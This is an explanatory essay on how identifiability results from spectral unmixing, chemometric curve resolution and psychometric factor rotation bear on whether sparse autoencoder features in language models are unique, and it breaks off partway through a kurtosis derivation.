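# What spectral unmixing, chemometrics and psychometrics teach about the uniqueness of sparse autoencoder features

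## Mixture models, factor models and sparse autoencoders

Researchers in spectral unmixing, chemometrics and psychometrics split measured data into hidden components. In spectral unmixing, the components are the materials in an aerial or satellite image. In chemometrics they are usually the compounds in a mixture, and in psychometrics they are the abilities or traits behind people's test scores. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) similarly splits the internal activations of a neural network, such as a language model. It is a small network with one hidden layer, and it rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

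Researchers in all of these fields face the question of which components are real when two decompositions fit the data equally well. Psychologists have argued about it since the 1930s, and chemists and remote-sensing researchers have proved theorems about it. Researchers began training SAEs on language models in earnest only in 2023.

### One equation in three fields

Put the data into a table X, with one row for each sample and one column for each channel that the instrument records. The shared model is

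X = AS.

Each row of S is the profile of one component across the channels. Each row of A lists how much of each component one sample contains, so a sample is a weighted sum of profiles. The choice of letters varies, and many authors put the samples in columns, but the product is the same.

A chemist who shines light through a mixture gets a spectrum, a list of how strongly the mixture absorbs at each wavelength. In the simplest case, this spectrum is the sum of the pure compounds' spectra, weighted by their concentrations. Tauler (2001), in *Calculation of maximum and minimum band boundaries of feasible solutions*, writes this as D = CSᵀ + E, where D holds the measured spectra, C the concentrations, S the pure spectra and E the part of D that CSᵀ doesn't explain. The chemist starts without knowing C or S, and often without knowing the number of compounds.

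A hyperspectral camera records the light from every pixel of a scene in many narrow wavelength bands, and one pixel may cover several materials. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) gives the example of a pixel that is 30% grass and 70% road, whose spectrum is 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times the spectrum of road. Researchers call the pure spectra endmembers and the shares abundances. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (Garrett, Vishnu and colleagues, 2026) gives two physical constraints on the model, that no material covers a negative area and that the shares in a pixel add up to one. The model also assumes that each photon interacts with only one material. This is roughly true of a scene laid out like a checkerboard, according to *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012), but it fails where light bounces from one object to another before reaching the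 detector.

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) is the problem of finding two nonnegative matrices whose product is X. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, list hyperspectral imaging and the chemists' problem among the applications of NMF.

In psychology, the rows of X are people and the columns are test questions. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, imagine students sitting an exam. An analyst approximates their answers with two factors and finds on inspection that one looks like linguistic intelligence and the other like logical-mathematical intelligence. The entries of A are factor scores, one for each student and factor, and the entries of S are loadings, which relate each factor to each question. Both scores and loadings can be negative. According to Rohe and Zeng, factor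 analysis aimed from the beginning to approximate the data well with few dimensions and to find factors that stand for what the psychologist Louis Thurstone called "scientifically meaningful" categories. A good approximation does not guarantee that the factors are meaningful.

### Equal fits from different components

Suppose a camera records only two bands, red and near-infrared. Grass reflects 10% of the red light and 50% of the near-infrared, and road reflects 20% of both. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) One pixel is 30% grass and another is 60% grass. An analyst who sees only the two pixels could arrive at either of these answers:

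| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of material 1 (red, near-infrared) | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.44 |
| Spectrum of material 2 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.14 |
| Shares in pixel 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shares in pixel 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Resulting pixel 1 | 0.17, 0.29 | 0.17, 0.29 |
| Resulting pixel 2 | 0.14, 0.38 | 0.14, 0.38 |

Both answers reproduce the data exactly, contain no negative numbers, and have shares that add up to one. But material 1 covers 30% of the first pixel in one answer and 50% in the other.

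A matrix T connects the two. Its rows here are (1.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The second set of shares is AT, and the second set of spectra is T⁻¹S. The same trick works with any invertible T, because T and its inverse cancel:

(AT)(T⁻¹S) = A(TT⁻¹)S = AS.

There are infinitely many invertible matrices, so there are infinitely many perfect fits. More samples do not help by themselves, since each new row a of A becomes aT. Statisticians call such a model unidentified. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, make a similar point by counting parameters. In their example, a hidden yes-or-no condition, depression, explains why fear and loathing tend to occur together. The model has five free parameters, but the data supply only three independent frequencies, however many people take part.

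Assumptions reduce the choice. The T with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) turns the second pixel's shares into 0.6 and −0.2, so nonnegativity excludes it. Adding a third pixel of pure grass, with shares (1, 0), also excludes the T behind the table, because that T would give the new pixel 120% of one material and −20% of the other. Extra samples therefore help once we make an assumption such as nonnegativity, but they may not help enough. In chemistry, nonnegativity usually leaves a band of valid profiles.

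Some choices of T are harmless because they change only the order, scale or sign of the components. A diagonal T can rescale them, for example by doubling a compound's concentrations and halving its spectrum. An entry of −1 on the diagonal flips the sign of both a profile and its amounts, which can happen in factor analysis but not where both must be nonnegative. Gillis and Rajkó therefore call an exact NMF identifiable if every other exact NMF of the same size differs from it only in order and positive scale. In models that allow negative values, a difference in sign is also trivial. A convention is enough to fix the scale. Tauler either sets the length of each spectrum to one or uses a known total concentration, and the sum-to-one rule fixes the scale for pixels.

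The same freedom also appears in neural network theory. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied networks that learn to classify data generated by hidden variables. They proved that with enough dimensions, the part of the best representation that affects the classification is a linear function of those variables, but the result doesn't determine which linear function. In their simulations at exact capacity, every type of network recovered the variables up to a linear map, but single neurons matched single variables only when the hidden variables were sparse and both the variables and the network's outputs were nonnegative.

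### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers want to explain how neural networks compute in terms of units that each have one meaning. Individual neurons often have several. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a direction across many neurons. SAEs are a tool for finding these directions. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

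An SAE takes as input an activation vector x, the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes one token (a word or a piece of one). The network itself stays as it is. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, an encoder and a decoder compute

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

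The encoder subtracts a learned offset, b_pre, from the input. For each latent, or hidden unit, it then takes the inner product of the result with a learned vector and adds a bias. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and sums the products. These directions make up the dictionary. In the notation of X = AS, with the offset subtracted from X, the codes are the rows of A and the decoder directions are the rows of S.

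Training adjusts all these weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The constant λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code. The penalty has an unwelcome side effect, since it shrinks all activations toward zero. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. The average number of active latents, called L0, is then k by construction. Scale needs a convention here too, because an SAE could make its activations ever smaller and its directions ever longer. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, prevents this by resetting every decoder direction to length one during training. Tauler does the same with spectra.

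In sparse autoencoders, sparsity plays the role that physical constraints play in the other fields. Applying a typical T to a table of sparse codes removes nearly all the zeros, so a limit of k active latents rules out that T. But a sparse code can fit well without revealing any structure. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every input perfectly by having a direction for every possible input.

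SAEs are attractive because they need no labels and yield units a person can inspect. One can read the texts on which a latent is active, or change its activation and observe what the model does. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried for investigating the model's behavior. Uniqueness matters in practice for this kind of use, because an auditor who finds a latent for deception inactive would want to know whether another dictionary that fits equally well has that latent at all.

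### Uniqueness, search and correspondence

Asking whether a component is real combines three questions with separate answers: whether the decomposition is unique given the data and the stated assumptions, whether the algorithm finds it, and whether it corresponds to something in the world or in the network.

The spark condition is central to proving that an SAE's dictionary is unique. It holds when two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same vector. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem from sparse coding to show that, for a dictionary of n directions, a suitable set of k·C(n, k)² sparse codes is enough to determine the dictionary, up to order and scale, among all dictionaries that satisfy the condition and fit the data exactly. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n directions. With 16 directions and three active, the formula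 gives 940,800 samples. With 32,768 directions and 32 active, it gives a 220-digit number, and no real training set comes near that size. Fewer samples may well be enough, but the theorem only shows that sparsity *can* determine a dictionary.

An algorithm can fail to find the best solution even when that solution is unique. Garrett and colleagues note that the objectives used in unmixing are non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a better solution exists. Some unmixing methods start from many initial guesses and choose among the results. SAE training is also non-convex, and runs with different random starts often produce different dictionaries.

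SAEs are also limited by their encoder, which must produce the code in a single pass, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each input separately. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual encoder is probably too simple to learn the classical solutions. Recovery also depends on the type of SAE. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 vectors in eight dimensions from 16 known directions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while a standard SAE reached 0.63.

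Correspondence is harder to test, because outside such experiments the network's true concepts are unknown. Nelson and colleagues therefore define identifiability for SAEs as agreement between independently trained runs, up to order and sign. Agreement is a precondition for correspondence, because two runs that disagree cannot both be right.

If changing a feature changes a model's behavior, that may not show that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Makelov and colleagues combined two directions in a model. One was correlated with a concept but disconnected from the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been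 using. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a feature is useful and whether the model itself computes with it.

### Correspondences and differences

Song and colleagues already write an SAE as a product of a dictionary and codes. The comparison with the other fields below is more a derivation from this shared equation than an established one.

| In X = AS | Chemistry | Remote sensing | Psychology | Sparse autoencoder |
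|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of X | Spectrum of a mixture | Spectrum of a pixel | One person's test scores | Activation vector for a token |
| Row of S | Pure spectrum | Endmember | Loadings of a factor | Decoder direction |
| Row of A | Concentrations | Abundances | Factor scores | Code |
| What restricts T | Nonnegativity, known totals or spectra | Nonnegativity, sum-to-one rule | A criterion for choosing the rotation | Nonnegative codes with few active latents |

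A theorem from one column holds in another only if its assumptions do, and several of them fail for SAEs.

| | Older fields | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Usually fewer than channels | More than dimensions (overcomplete) |
| Profiles | Nonnegative spectra; signed loadings | Signed directions |
| Total of the amounts | One for each pixel; known in some reactions | No rule |
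| Remainder | Noise and model error | Also contains information the network uses |
| Reference samples | Pure compounds and spectral libraries; none for factors | None outside synthetic data |

Overcompleteness probably matters most. Knowing the endmembers determines the abundances if the endmembers are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more directions than dimensions. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the vector (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, but it is also the first plus √2 times the third. Both codes are nonnegative and use two latents. This ambiguity remains even when the dictionary is fixed, so it adds to the freedom to choose T. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Sparse unmixing in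 remote sensing is similar, and *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023) describes it as a redundant linear model. However, its redundancy usually comes from a library of known spectra, while an SAE has to learn its dictionary.

Many uniqueness theorems for NMF require both matrices to be nonnegative. In an SAE, the activations are nonnegative but the dictionary can have entries of either sign. This is semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, for which *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives separate identifiability conditions for one type of autoencoder. Because its activations are nonnegative, a latent cannot represent the opposite of its own direction. Trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions for this reason, as Nelson and colleagues report from earlier work.

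Sparse autoencoders lack the sum-to-one rule, on which much of the geometry of unmixing depends. The rule places every pixel inside a shape whose corners are the endmembers, such as a triangle if there are three. For nonnegative data, one can impose the rule by dividing each column of the data by its total, as Gillis and Rajkó do. This generally doesn't work for activation vectors, because they have negative entries and their totals may be zero.

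The argument with T concerns decompositions with the same product AS, and the uniqueness theorems mostly assume that this product equals X, with no remainder. SAEs fall well short of that. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and substituted its reconstructions for the model's own activations. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, but that measure compares it with setting the whole layer to zero, which is a very weak baseline.

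A chemist who doubts a component can sometimes measure the pure compound and enter its spectrum as a fixed row of S, a constraint that Tauler's method allows. SAE researchers cannot do the same, because no one can obtain a pure sample of a feature in a language model. Psychologists have the same limitation with factors such as linguistic intelligence.

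## A chemical reaction with a continuum of valid decompositions

Chemists often follow a reaction by recording a spectrum of the mixture at regular intervals, so each column of A shows how the concentration of one compound changes over time. In 1971 Lawton and Sylvestre showed that for two compounds, nonnegativity narrows the choice of S and A to a range, which they worked out exactly. Borgen and Kowalski mapped the range for three compounds in 1985. One of the fast numerical methods was extended to four compounds in 2013, according to *On the ambiguity underlying multivariate curve resolution methods* (Sawall, Schröder and colleagues, 2019). Chemists call this lack of a unique answer rotational ambiguity, although the matrix T that connects two valid answers need not be a rotation.

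### Two compounds and two channels

Suppose an instrument records two channels, and two compounds have the spectra (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). (These numbers are invented too.) Every mixture contains between 20% and 80% of compound 1, so its value on channel 1 lies between 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two values in each spectrum add to 1, so the channel 1 value determines the whole spectrum, and we can draw every spectrum as a point on a line from 0 to 1.

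An analyst who sees only the mixtures has to place the two pure spectra on this line, at p for compound 1 and q for compound 2. The share of compound 1 in a mixture at m is then (m − q)/(p − q). This share stays between 0 and 1 for all the mixtures only if p is at least 0.68 and q is at most 0.32. Absorption can't be negative, so p also can't exceed 1 and q can't fall below 0. Every pair within these limits fits the data exactly.

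| p | q | Share of compound 1 across all mixtures | Share of compound 1 in the mixture at m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (true) | 0.20 (true) | 20% to 80% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 32% to 68% | 50% |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0% to 100% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 0% to 53% | 26% |
| 0.68 | 0.00 | 47% to 100% | 74% |

For a mixture that is really half compound 1, the valid answers run from 26% to 74%.

More mixtures of the same kind would not help, because they would also fall between 0.32 and 0.68. A pure sample of each compound would widen the span of the data to 0.2 through 0.8, but p could still be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. The range for p is the same if there are no pure samples but each compound absorbs on only one channel, so that the true spectra are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With both pure samples and single-channel absorption, the data reach from 0 to 1, and the only solution is p = 1 and q = 0. In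 general, an interval shrinks to a point only where the data reach the limit that nonnegativity sets.

An analyst can also get a single answer by assuming one of these conditions. Assuming that the most extreme mixtures are pure gives a p of 0.68 and a q of 0.32, while assuming that each compound is invisible on one channel gives a p of 1 and a q of 0. Both answers are wrong for the original mixtures.

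### The area of feasible solutions

Real spectra have hundreds of channels, so the chemist first has to reduce the problem to a few dimensions. The tool for this is the singular value decomposition,

X = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length one and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values in decreasing order. For s compounds with linearly independent spectra and concentrations, noise-free data have exactly s singular values above zero. If we keep only those and the vectors that belong to them, every candidate answer has the form

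A = UΣT⁻¹, S = TVᵀ

for some invertible s × s matrix T. (T now multiplies the spectra, whereas in the grass and road example it multiplied the shares.)

One of the data sets that Sawall, Schröder and colleagues use has 850 spectra with 645 channels each and three absorbing compounds. A and S together contain 4,485 unknown numbers, but T contains only nine. The order of the compounds is arbitrary, so any spectrum in a valid answer is also the first row of S in some valid answer, and the three numbers in the first row of T are enough to describe it. The scale is also arbitrary, so we can set the first of these numbers to one. The Perron-Frobenius theorem for nonnegative matrices guarantees that this number is never zero, as long as the data don't split into unrelated blocks. That leaves two numbers, so each candidate spectrum is a point in a plane. The area of feasible solutions, or AFS, is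 the set of all points that belong to at least one valid answer. The concentration profiles have their own AFS.

For two compounds the AFS consists of two intervals, [a, b] and [c, d]. Sawall, Jürß and colleagues (2015), in *On the analysis and computation of the area of feasible solutions*, give the endpoints:

a = −min V_i1/V_i2 over the channels i with V_i2 > 0

d = −max V_i1/V_i2 over the channels i with V_i2 < 0

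b = min U_i2σ₂/(U_i1σ₁) over all samples i

c = max U_i2σ₂/(U_i1σ₁) over all samples i

The two singular values are σ₁ and σ₂. The outer endpoints, a and d, are the last points at which a spectrum is nonnegative, and b and c are the edges of the data. In the two-channel example, if the mixtures are spread evenly around half-and-half, the columns of V are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A spectrum with channel-one value p then has the coordinate 2p − 1. The formulas give the intervals [−1, −0.36] and [0.36, 1], which correspond to values of p from 0 to 0.32 and from 0.68 to 1. Lawton and Sylvestre did not fix the scale, so their plot shows two cones from the origin. Cutting the cones with a vertical line gives the two intervals.

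### A triangle between two polygons

With three compounds, the measured spectra are points in a plane. The inner polygon is the smallest convex polygon that contains them. The outer polygon contains all the points that represent nonnegative spectra.

A full decomposition corresponds to a triangle whose corners are the three pure spectra. S is nonnegative if the corners lie within the outer polygon. A is nonnegative if the triangle encloses the inner polygon, because every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners with nonnegative weights. So a spectrum belongs to the AFS exactly when a triangle with a corner at that point fits between the two polygons. For s compounds, the triangle becomes a simplex with s corners in s − 1 dimensions, and the polygons become polytopes.

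In a simulated reaction, Sawall and colleagues test whether the point (1, 0), which lies inside the outer polygon, can be a corner of a valid triangle. If the other two corners also stay inside the polygon, one side of the triangle cuts through the data and a concentration becomes negative. Widening the triangle to enclose the data pushes a corner outside the polygon, which gives one spectrum negative absorption. No triangle works, so (1, 0) is not a valid spectrum even though all its values are nonnegative. The point (1.5, −0.5) passes the test, and the positions of the other two corners can still vary.

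Borgen and Kowalski turned this condition into a drawing, now called a Borgen plot. It starts with a line that touches the inner polygon and crosses the outer one at two points. Through each of these points runs one other line that touches the inner polygon. These two new lines meet at the third corner of a triangle that fits tightly around the data. If that corner is inside the outer polygon, it lies on the inner boundary of the AFS. Rotating the first line around the inner polygon traces out the whole inner boundary, and the rest of the boundary belongs to the outer polygon.

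According to the 2015 review by Sawall and colleagues, the AFS of experimental data with three compounds has so far been either three separate islands or a single ring around the origin. Each island contains the candidate spectra for one compound. The islands can differ in size, so one compound's spectrum may be fixed while another's is not. A ring is worse for the chemist because a continuous series of valid spectra connects one compound to the next.

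### Methods that report one answer or two

Chemists who analyze such data commonly use multivariate curve resolution by alternating least squares (MCR-ALS), and most don't compute an AFS. MCR-ALS starts from a guess for S, finds the A that fits the data best, then finds the best S for that A, and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. RDocumentation's *Multivariate Curve Resolution Alternating Least Squares* lists nonnegativity, normalization and unimodality (a profile has only one peak) among the usual constraints. The method returns one A and one S. If the constraints leave a range of solutions, the starting guess influences which one it returns. In the two-channel example, a run could end at any row of the table with zero error, so the quality of the fit doesn't show whether other solutions exist.

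MCR-BANDS, which grew out of Tauler's work on band boundaries, looks for the extremes instead. For each compound i, it finds the valid answers that minimize and maximize

‖aᵢsᵢ‖ / ‖AS‖,

where aᵢ is the compound's column of A, sᵢ is its row of S, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio measures how much of the total signal the compound accounts for. In the example, it is smallest for compound 1 at p = 1 and q = 0.32, and largest at p = 0.68 and q = 0. These are both ends of the range for p.

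Neymeyr, Golshan and colleagues (2019), in *Does the signal contribution function attain its extrema on the boundary*, proved that the extremes always enclose the range for noise-free data with two compounds. As a counterexample for three compounds, they simulated a chain of reactions in which one of the maximizing profiles lies in the interior of the AFS, so some valid profiles lie beyond the supposed extreme. They needed some effort to find this example, so the failure may be uncommon, but a band from MCR-BANDS is not guaranteed to enclose the range when there are more than two compounds.

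### How noise sets the size of the range

The geometry assumes that the data have an exact nonnegative factorization, which measured spectra often lack. *Handling experimental data in FACPACK* (Sawall, Kubis and colleagues, 2026) examines a reaction in which one rhodium compound turns into a second and then a third. FACPACK is the group's software for computing the AFS. The data are 208 infrared spectra at 1,453 wavenumbers, and the noise is low. But subtracting the background left many small negative values, and no combination of the three main singular vectors gives a spectrum without negative entries. Under strict nonnegativity, the outer polygon is therefore empty, and so is the AFS.

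FACPACK therefore accepts negative entries up to a fraction ε of a profile's largest value, with separate tolerances for spectra and concentrations. To choose ε, Sawall and colleagues smooth the data and treat what the smoothing removes as noise. They then average the size of the most negative entry and 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, both relative to the largest value in the data. They use 2.5 because only about 0.6% of values in a normal distribution fall that far below the mean.

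For the rhodium data, this gave a tolerance of 0.29% for the spectra and 0.10% for the concentrations. The resulting AFS contained only two of the three true spectra, so they multiplied the spectral tolerance by four. They could see that a spectrum was missing because they had reference spectra. A chemist studying unknown compounds would have had a plausible-looking range that left out one of the true spectra.

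The margin between a tolerance that is too strict and one that is too loose can be narrow. For the data set with 850 spectra in the 2019 chapter by Sawall and colleagues, tolerances of 0.27% for spectra and 0.04% for concentrations exclude some of the true profiles. The 2015 review analyzes spectra of the same three compounds, and its three islands merge into a ring at a tolerance of 0.8%. In the two-channel example, accepting negative entries of up to 5% widens the range for p by about a fifth, from between 0.68 and 1 to between 0.66 and 1.05.

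Random noise is easier to handle than systematic error. In simulated data with known random noise, the estimated tolerances gave nearly the same AFS as the noise-free data. Another experiment had a systematic error, a slightly distorted baseline. The nonnegative answers made no chemical sense, and the plausible answer had broad negative stretches in two of its spectra. These canceled out in the product AS, so they weren't visible in the data. A tolerance large enough to admit the plausible answer would have made the range too wide to be useful. Sawall and colleagues corrected the baseline instead, but still had to use four times the estimated tolerance.

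### Ranges for sparse autoencoders

Researchers could also report a range for sparse autoencoders, showing how far a latent's direction can turn, or how much its activation on one input can change, before the dictionary fits worse or the codes become less sparse. Training with different seeds gives a few points in this range but doesn't show its limits.

The geometry applies only partly to sparse autoencoders. Their decoder directions can have negative entries, which removes the outer polytope, so p in the two-channel example could be any number from 0.68 upward. Sparse autoencoders are also overcomplete, and the formula S = TVᵀ cannot produce more directions than the activation space has dimensions. With an overcomplete dictionary, a choice of corners also no longer determines the codes.

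Sparsity has to supply the missing limit, and the two-channel example shows how the penalty in SAE training would do so. If an SAE has two latents, no offset and directions of length one, and fits the data exactly, its activations for every mixture add up to 1.00 if p = 1 and q = 0, to 0.82 for the true spectra, and to 0.75 if p = 0.68 and q = 0.32. The last pair has the lowest penalty of all valid pairs, since narrowing the angle between the directions always lowers the sum. The penalty therefore selects a single pair, but not the true spectra. It would select the true spectra if the data included pure samples of both compounds. This is arithmetic on a toy example rather than an experiment on a trained SAE, but it suggests that the penalty finds the true directions only if some inputs contain one feature without the other.

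Computing the whole range is much harder for large dictionaries. Even finding one factorization is NP-hard in general, as *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives an algorithm that finds an exact factorization of an n × m matrix into r components, if one exists, in time that grows as (nm)^(c·r²·2ʳ), where c is a constant. The exponent is 72c for three components and 102,400c for ten. This is a worst-case bound, and practical methods do far better on typical data.

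The methods for mapping an AFS also scale badly with the number of components, s. The 2015 review covers two, three and four components. The simplest method tests every point on a grid, and making the grid κ times finer multiplies the computation by κ to the power s − 1. Each test searches over (s − 1)² unknowns, which is four for three components but more than a billion for 32,768, a common size for an SAE.

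Laursen and Hobolth (2021), in *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions*, avoid the map and work with any number of components. They start from one valid factorization and repeatedly change one profile sᵢ by mixing it with another:

sᵢ′ = (1 − λ)sᵢ + λsⱼ.

The amounts change to keep the product the same. Simple formulas give the lowest and highest λ that keep everything nonnegative. Starting from the true spectra in the two-channel example, λ for compound 1 can go from −1/3 to 0.2, which moves p from 1 to 0.68. The algorithm picks a random λ, favoring values near the ends, then moves on to the next profile. After many rounds, the smallest and largest values seen for each entry form its range.

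Laursen and Hobolth applied the method to mutation counts from cancer genomes, where the components are the processes that cause mutations. With three components, the ranges agreed with those from an established chemometric method. In data from 24 patients with lung cancer, the ranges were still wide with five components. Laursen and Hobolth ran the algorithm with up to ten components. The algorithm can give ranges that are too narrow, because it takes small steps from one starting point and cannot reach a separate region of valid answers.

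Sawall, Andersons and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-based computation of the sets of feasible solutions and feasible bands*, extended the algorithm to noisy spectra. The extended version took 22.8 seconds on a reaction with four absorbing compounds, compared with 27.8 minutes for an older method. Ten components is still hundreds of times fewer than the number of latents in even a small SAE, but each step involves only two components, so the step can be tried on a dictionary of any size.

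For an SAE, mixing direction i with direction j changes the activations to

zᵢ′ = zᵢ/(1 − λ), zⱼ′ = zⱼ − λzᵢ/(1 − λ).

If λ is positive, zⱼ′ becomes negative on any input where latent i is active and latent j is not. If λ is negative, latent j becomes active on those inputs, which makes the code less sparse. So if we allow neither negative activations nor additional active latents, the two directions can mix only when latent j is active on every input that activates latent i. Otherwise λ must be zero. This derivation covers only changes to two latents at a time, and it doesn't show whether an SAE's encoder could compute the new codes in a single pass.

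The condition is also fragile, because a single input that activates latent i without latent j reduces the range to a point. Applying it to a trained SAE would require a tolerance for such exceptions, like the chemists' tolerance for negative entries. The chemists' method of estimating that tolerance relies on random noise, but the reconstruction error of an SAE is partly systematic, like the distorted baseline.

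## Mental test scores and the choice of rotation

Factor scores and loadings can both be negative, so psychologists can't use the non-negativity constraints that narrow a chemist's range of answers. The classical model instead requires the factors to be uncorrelated and to have variance one. This excludes most choices of T but allows every rotation of the factors.

### Correlations that fit every rotation

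Factor analysts traditionally start from the correlations between tests. With uncorrelated factors of variance one, the model predicts the correlation matrix

C = SᵀS + Ψ,

where S holds the loadings and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with the part of each test's variance that the factors don't explain. Rotated loadings SᵀR predict exactly the same correlations, because R cancels with its transpose just as T canceled with its inverse:

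(SᵀR)(SᵀR)ᵀ = SᵀRRᵀS = SᵀS.

In this invented example, the second pair of factors is the first pair turned by 45 degrees, and 0.57 stands for 0.8/√2:

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | General | Verbal versus mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Both pairs give a correlation of 0.64 between vocabulary and reading and zero between vocabulary and algebra. One psychologist could report two separate abilities, and another a general ability plus a leaning toward words or numbers.

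In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Looking beyond the correlations doesn't help in that case, because means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution. For the usual conclusion, Rohe and Zeng quote lecture notes in which the statistician Cosma Shalizi asks "how on Earth can we interpret" factors that anyone can rotate at will.

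### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone proposed in 1935 to choose the rotation with the fewest nonzero loadings, so that each test depends on as few factors as possible. He called this simple structure and in 1947 gave five rules for recognizing it. For example, every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and only a few tests should load on both factors of any pair. A plot of one factor's loadings against another's then has most of its points near the origin or along two streaks, which show where the axes belong. Thurstone inspected these plots for every pair of factors and rotated the axes by hand. If the points filled a circle evenly, he found no choice of axes convincing. He had no proof that a simple structure was unique, and wrote only that his rules "probably constitute sufficient conditions."

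Kaiser replaced this judgment by eye with a formula in 1958. For a table U with n rows, his varimax criterion selects the rotation R that maximizes

v(R) = Σ_ℓ [ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢℓ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢℓ²)² ],

where uᵢℓ is the entry in row i and column ℓ of UR. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared entries in one column, which is high if a few entries are large and the rest are near zero. In the example, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of about 0.10. The squared loadings on the general factor are all 0.32, with a variance of zero. Varimax therefore selects the verbal and mathematical factors.

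If the columns of U are perpendicular and have length one, the second term in the brackets is the same for every rotation, so varimax maximizes the sum of the fourth powers. Bing, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* that varimax is then the same as quartimax, another classical criterion.

For decades, textbooks repeated Anderson and Rubin's result, then added that rotated factors are often easier to interpret. Some current work still treats rotation as an aid to interpretation. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) first tests whether a set of directions in word data jointly predicts an outcome, then applies varimax to make the directions readable. It does not test the rotated axes separately. In one simulation with a planted second predictor, the second rotated axis helped to predict the outcome but did not match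 the planted predictor.

### How heavy tails reveal the axes

Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax can do more than make a table of loadings easier to read. Their argument starts from a theorem that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian variables is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of such data is a round cloud with no preferred direction. By Maxwell's theorem, independent variables have this property only if they are Gaussian. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the cloud has preferred directions, even though the correlations don't show them.

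Varimax finds these directions through kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The excess kurtosis of a variable z with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

κ = E[(z − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3.

It is zero for a Gaussian variable and positive for a heavy-tailed, or leptokurtic, one. Take two independent factors z₁ and z₂ with mean zero, variance one and the same κ. An axis at an angle θ between them measures y = z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ. Independence removes the terms with odd powers, so

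E[y⁴] = (3 + κ)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6cos²θ sin²θ = 3 + κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

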